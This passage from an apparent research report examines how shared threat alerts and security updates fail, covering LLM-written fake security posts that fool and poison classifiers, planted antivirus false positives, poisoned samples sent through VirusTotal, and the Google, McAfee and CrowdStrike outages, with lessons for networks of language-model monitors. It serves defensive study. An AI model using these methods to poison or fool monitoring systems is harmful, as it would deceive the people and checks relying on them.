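There is little evidence on how organisations use shared threat intelligence. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals in the Netherlands and Japan whose organisations paid for threat intelligence. The paid providers attach a confidence level to their alerts, so the interviews give some idea of how customers handle scores like MISP's, although none of the findings concern those scores directly.

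Most of the 14 judged their sources informally, and only six had defined any criteria. One research manager described the method as "just a feeling of the analysts". Three said that their detection process did not distinguish between paid and free alerts. Another head of security operations called one paid source worse than useless because checking its false alarms took so much time.

The customers cared most about saving analysts' time. They preferred short, selective lists and worried much less about the threats those lists left out. A receiver with these priorities would set a high threshold for blocking, which protects against careless false alerts but not against a false alert that a trusted source reports with high confidence. The sample is too small to show how common these habits are, but it shows that a platform can't assume its scores will affect what receivers block.

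### Fake reports written by language models

Written reports and social-media posts add another way to introduce false information, since software increasingly reads them and extracts the alerts. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, tested the first step of such a system in the laboratory. They had language models write 11,074 short posts that sounded like security warnings but had nothing to do with security. Analysts removed 1,340 unconvincing ones. The researchers then gave the rest to classifiers that select security-related posts, and repeated the test with longer texts. The false-positive rates were:

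| Classifier | Short posts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised classifier | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68% | 69% |

GPT-5-mini, the newest model tested, did only a little better than GPT-4o. Both are well behind the models available at the end of 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. The 97% also depends on which posts the analysts selected. Of all the posts the models wrote, the specialised classifier accepted 85%. The researchers had refined the posts until they fooled this classifier, which may be one reason it did worse than the general models.

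The classifiers checked whether a post was about security, not whether it was true. Even a perfect classifier would therefore let through a false claim that a real product has a dangerous flaw. These rates measure how easily irrelevant text gets past the first filter. Stopping false alerts requires a later step that checks the claim itself.

Accepted fake posts can do lasting damage if the system is trained on them. Shafee and colleagues added the fake posts to the specialised classifier's training data in seven rounds. Its F1 score, which combines missed threats and false alarms, was still 0.90 after 4,500 fakes but had fallen to 0.57 after 9,402. An attacker would need many fakes to do this much damage, and Shafee and colleagues assumed that analysts would confirm every one. The analysts in the study had judged only whether the posts resembled security texts, and they knew that all of them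 were fake.

Shafee and colleagues report that confirmed cases of attackers poisoning a threat intelligence platform rarely become public, but that reports of invented data breaches have reached feeds before anyone verified them. They recommend checking the history of a claim's author and comparing the claim with structured records, such as the public database of software vulnerabilities. A strict version of this check would also hold back true warnings, because some threats appear on social media first. In earlier work they cite, relevant posts appeared up to 148 days before the vulnerability entered the database.

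## Incidents in which a shared alert or update failed everywhere

Planting a false label on a harmless file directly tests whether antivirus engines copy each other, because an engine that examines the file properly should not produce the same label.

### False labels planted on harmless files

In 2009, a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky to detect it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file. Kaspersky then ran a larger version of the test, which it described in *On the way to better testing*, a post on its research site Securelist. It created 20 harmless files, added a false detection for ten of them, and kept uploading all 20 to VirusTotal over the next few days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies also flagged those ten files.

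Fourteen vendors was the maximum, and ESET's *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) points out that several vendors detected only one or two of the files. ESET is a rival of Kaspersky, and its own product had flagged none of them. At least one vendor called the files merely "suspicious", and only in its online scanner. Kaspersky itself thought that aggressive heuristics, rules of thumb for catching unknown malware, had probably caused some of the detections. Heuristics should flag files with and without a false label about equally often, so the ten files without one could have shown how many detections heuristics caused, but Kaspersky's post gives no results for those files. The test shows that a false label can reach many vendors within days, but not how much of the spread was copying.

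Kaspersky blamed the way reviewers tested antivirus products. Reviewers used hundreds of thousands of samples, too many to check, and often counted a file as malware because several scanners flagged it. A product that correctly cleared a harmless file then got a worse score, which gave vendors an incentive to copy each other's detections. A network that rates its AI monitors by their agreement with the majority would create the same incentive. ESET thought the real problem was that vendors added detections without validating them, but the two companies later agreed on the main points in a joint statement, *Cascading false positives*.

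ESET also said the false labels might have taught some products a false general rule. At least two products reportedly went on to flag a simple program built with the same compiler and settings as the test files. If the planted labels caused this, deleting them would not have been enough to repair those products.

Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, Dr.Web, ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and said they were clean. Seven products flagged them at once, and a week later half of the products did. Unlike Kaspersky, Dr.Web never flagged the files itself, so the first seven verdicts were probably ordinary mistakes that other vendors then followed. Sharov was recalling a test of two files years later, but his account suggests that a false alarm can spread even if nobody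 intends it to.

VirusTotal tightened its rules in May 2016. Companies using its private automated service now had to add their own scanner to the public results, and new scanners needed certification or an independent review, according to *Darwinism in IT Security, Pt. 3*, a blog post by Kaspersky's chief executive. A certified scanner can still copy other scanners' verdicts. *False Alarm Test September 2025*, by the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, reported that vendors sometimes defend a false alarm by pointing out that other vendors flag the same file, and that the laboratory was seeing this more often.

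### The poisoned samples of 2012 and 2013

Kaspersky could plant its labels because it was a vendor. In 2012 and 2013, unknown attackers got vendors to produce false labels for them. Two Microsoft researchers, Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, reconstructed the method:

1. The attackers took a clean file, such as printer software, and inserted fragments of antivirus signatures, the patterns by which products recognise malware.
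2. They uploaded the altered file to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides the sender's address.
3. Some vendors' products recognised the fragments and flagged the file. Many vendors then shared it further and wrote signatures for it.
4. Microsoft's automated system took the file for disguised malware and generated a signature of its own. But the signature matched the clean code in the file, so it also matched the original program.

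On 7 March 2013, a day after hundreds of these files had arrived, Microsoft's products began to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility. This affected hundreds of thousands of customers, according to Jia and Batchelder (2013) in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*. Microsoft corrected the detections within eight hours. From late April, the attackers sent about 2,000 junk files, apparently to probe the signatures for weaknesses, and one of these almost caused another false alarm.

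Kaspersky's own false alarms had developed more slowly. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015), Eugene Kaspersky, the company's chief executive, wrote that its laboratory had received several dozen altered copies of legitimate programs over several months, including the Steam games client and the Chinese messaging program QQ. The system stored the copies as malware. In November 2012, after the programs' owners had released new versions, the system found that these closely resembled the stored copies and flagged the new versions. Much like the harmful memory note in the payment example, the poisoned entries had stayed inactive until an ordinary software update triggered them.

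Trust weighting could have made the attack easier. According to Batchelder and Jia, one step in such an attack is finding out which vendors' verdicts the target trusts. The attacker can then insert fragments of those vendors' signatures. The vendors may fully deserve their good records, because the attacker fools them without compromising them.

Two of the altered files also appeared in the August 2013 test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that receives samples from sharing services and relies partly on vendors to vet them. A vendor that had correctly classified these files as harmless could have lost points in the test.

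Microsoft responded by automatically detecting clean files that had been altered and by requiring its automatic signatures to match a file's hash. An exact match protects the original program but misses malware that has been changed even slightly. Microsoft also stopped automatically giving weight to other vendors' detections of a sample, and wanted companies that share samples to attest to the samples' origin.

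### The allegations against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of secretly running attacks to make rival antivirus products flag good files. They said its researchers had spent weeks or months at a time working out how to do this. The attacks allegedly continued on and off for more than ten years, peaking between 2009 and 2013, and targeted Microsoft, AVG and Avast, among others. The two also said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against rivals he thought were copying his company's work.

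Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running a secret campaign against competitors and called such actions unethical and illegal. It described the 2010 test as a single, public experiment with useless files that could not have disrupted anyone's computer, and pointed out that it had given all the samples to journalists. It also said it had been among the victims in 2012. Eugene Kaspersky called the accusations complete nonsense.

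Two weeks later, a second Reuters report, published in The Moscow Times as *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*, quoted e-mails from 2009. In them, Eugene Kaspersky appeared to urge staff to use false positives against AVG, and to say that a similar trick had worked against a Chinese competitor. The e-mails do not confirm that an attack on AVG took place. In a further statement, Kaspersky Lab (2015) said the e-mails might not be genuine and came from anonymous sources with a hidden agenda.

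The public evidence does not establish who was responsible. The former employees described a technique that matches the attacks, but they remained anonymous and declined to describe any specific attack in detail. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case. Sharov doubted the story and questioned its timing, although he had reason to welcome a rival's embarrassment. Avast's chief operating officer suspected malware writers who attacked the industry for fun. According to Eugene Kaspersky, antivirus companies discussed the attacks at a private meeting in 2013 and considered both a rival vendor and a criminal group trying to learn how to avoid detection as suspects.

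Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit, because the industry's systems "were based on trust" and needed fixing in any case. That is a reasonable technical priority, but the operators of an alert network also have to decide whom to exclude, and they can't hold anyone responsible for samples that arrive anonymously through a public service.

### Google's warning on every website

In the best-documented accidental failures, one company sent faulty data directly to every user, so no copying between users was needed. On the morning of 31 January 2009, Google added an entry to its list of harmful websites that consisted only of "/". Its software treated this as matching every web address, so nearly all search results worldwide carried the warning "This site may harm your computer".

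According to Google's first explanation, reproduced in The Next Web's *Google Broke Because of Human Error!?* (2009), the warnings began to appear between 6:27 and 6:40 a.m. Pacific time and began to disappear between 7:10 and 7:25, after engineers restored the earlier file. Each user was affected for about 40 minutes. Recovery was quick because the list was on Google's own servers and nobody had to repair a computer.

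Google released the list in stages, but the whole release took only 13 minutes, and the correction began to take effect 30 minutes after the last stage. A staged release limits the damage only if there is enough time between stages for a person or an automatic check to notice a problem.

Google's first explanation also implied that the list came from StopBadware, a non-profit organisation. iTnews' *Google glitch puts surfers in a quandary* reported that StopBadware quickly denied supplying the bad data. In its corrected explanation, Google said that it maintained the list itself. A network that had automatically lowered its trust in the supposed source would have penalised the wrong organisation.

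### McAfee's faulty signature file

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a signature file that mistook svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, for a virus. On computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, McAfee's software quarantined or deleted svchost.exe. The computers then restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections. A recent change to McAfee's testing environment had let the faulty signature file through.

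Many companies used a central McAfee tool to distribute signatures to all their computers. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, reported that the tool seemed to have made the faulty file spread faster, and that it could not repair computers that had no network connection. McAfee issued a corrected file the same day, but technicians usually had to go to each machine. The tool was still useful for machines that had not yet crashed, and one administrator who commented on Bruneau's report had used it to stop the spread. Another company had avoided the problem by testing each new file on a small group of computers first.

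McAfee said that the error affected less than 0.5% of its business customers but would not say how many computers were affected. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* cites guesses of up to 300,000 computers and an estimate of 30 minutes to repair each one. If both were right, the repairs would have taken 150,000 hours. AFP's *McAfee* (2010) reports that criminals exploited the error by setting up websites that offered help but delivered malware.

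McAfee promised extra tests for updates that could affect important system files and, according to ITBusiness.ca, planned to list system files that its products should never remove. The company had made similar mistakes before. A file released in March 2006 made its software quarantine or delete Microsoft Excel and hundreds of other programs, as Naraine (2006) described in *McAfee Gaffe Causes Chaos*. In July 2009, an update crashed computers running an older version of the product, according to Virus Bulletin's *Serious false positive hits users of old McAfee engines* (2009).

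### CrowdStrike's content update

CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out new detection rules that crashed Windows. It withdrew them 78 minutes later. By then they had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to a Microsoft figure quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many were in hospitals, airlines and other large organisations.

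CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule for checking activity on a computer. This type was defined with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules had a wildcard in the 21st field, which accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read a 21st value. One of the new rules required a specific value in that field, so the sensor read past the end of its list in memory and crashed. Windows crashed with it because this part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

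Several checks had missed the mismatch:

- When CrowdStrike built the sensor, no check compared the number of fields with the number of values.
- The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field.
- A stress test in March 2024 used a rule that matched any value, so it did not expose the error either.
- The program that validated new rules assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
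- CrowdStrike did not run the new rules in the sensor itself before releasing them.

Four earlier rules of this type had worked without trouble in March and April. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists these successes, the March test and trust in the validator as reasons for releasing the July rules. But none of the earlier rules had used the faulty part of the sensor, so their success was no evidence that the July rules would work. A trust score for updates could fail in the same way.

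CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor's code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The AI models in the sensor went through the same process. The company classed detection rules as configuration data, not code, so that it could respond to new attacks quickly. It released 10 to 12 rule updates a day, according to TechTarget, and sent each one to all customers at once.

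Withdrawing the rules protected computers that had not yet received them, but computers that crashed at every startup could not reliably download the correction. Ten days later, on 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again.

CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of values and made the sensor check that a value exists before reading it. It now tests every field with a specific value and each new rule before release. It releases rules to a small test group first and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period at each step, and customers can decide when and where to install them. VentureBeat's *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity* adds that the sensor can now recognise repeated crashes and switch itself to a safe mode. These are mostly the company's own descriptions, so they are better evidence that the safeguards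 exist than that they would work well in another emergency.

Microsoft has worked on the other half of the problem, that a faulty security product could crash the whole computer. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (June 2025) announced a private preview of a system that lets security products run outside the kernel, as ordinary programs do. *Preparing for what's next* (November 2025) presented further Windows changes meant to speed up recovery. CrowdStrike had warned in 2024 that much work remained before a robust security product could do without a kernel driver. Running outside the kernel would also not prevent an error like McAfee's, in which the product worked as designed and removed an essential file.

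### Which safeguards would have helped

| Case | Independent check | Staged release with waiting periods | Automatic rollback | List of things never to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky test | Yes, by analysing the files | Little, as nobody used the files | Little | No, the files were new |
| Poisoned samples | Yes, but not by asking other vendors | In the printer case | Would have shortened the damage | Only if it covered the original programs and their new versions |
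| Google | Yes, by testing known harmless sites | Yes | Would have shortened the damage | For listed sites only |
| McAfee | Yes, by testing on the affected Windows version | Yes | Only if each computer could do it offline | Yes |
| CrowdStrike | Yes, by running the rules on a test computer | Yes | Only if each computer could do it after a crash | No, the rules crashed the sensor itself |

An independent check would have helped in every case, but only if it examined the file or ran the update. Asking more vendors for their verdicts would not have helped against the poisoned samples, because the attackers had designed them to fool several vendors. Identity checks and trust scores would not have prevented the three accidents, because each update came from the company that customers had chosen to trust.

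A list of items that must never be blocked protects only what someone thought to include. Microsoft already had large lists of clean files in 2013, and its products still flagged the printer software. A list that identifies programs by their exact files also fails when a publisher releases a new version, as happened with Steam and QQ. A list based on the publisher's digital signature would cover new versions, but it would also protect malware signed with a stolen key.

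Staged release works best when errors are obvious, and the first group must be small. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that crashed, it would still have disabled 85,000. While the remaining customers wait for an update, they are unprotected against the attack it was meant to stop, which is why CrowdStrike had released its rules to all customers at once.

None of these failures occurred in a network of language-model monitors. Agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated through a shared repository in July 2026, but they were not monitors. Networks of language-model monitors should still be vulnerable to the failures of central distribution if they use a hub. If the ten payment monitors adopted new list entries one company at a time, the false alert about the parts supplier would block one company's payments and probably prompt a phone call. The harmful memory note would pass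 through all ten companies without causing trouble, unless each stage lasted more than three weeks or someone tested the note with a forged invoice.

### Harm prevented and failures never reported

Incident reports describe failures without showing how rare they are. CrowdStrike was sending out 10 to 12 updates a day, or roughly 4,000 a year, and its report does not estimate how many attacks those updates stopped. Without that number, nobody can calculate whether delaying every update by an hour or a day would prevent more harm than it caused. The same is true of VirusTotal, where the exchange that spread the poisoned samples also gave vendors early access to real malware.

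The number of failures is also uncertain. Security executives told Reuters that companies catch many false alarms after only a few customers are affected, and that antivirus products produce false alarms for many reasons. This makes deliberate ones hard to count. Microsoft searched three months of its records for signs that attackers had already used its products against someone, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

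Public cases are also much more likely to involve false alarms and crashes than missed threats, because nobody complains about a missed threat at first. If an update made every product overlook one kind of malware, investigators who later discovered that malware might blame the attackers' skill and never examine the update.
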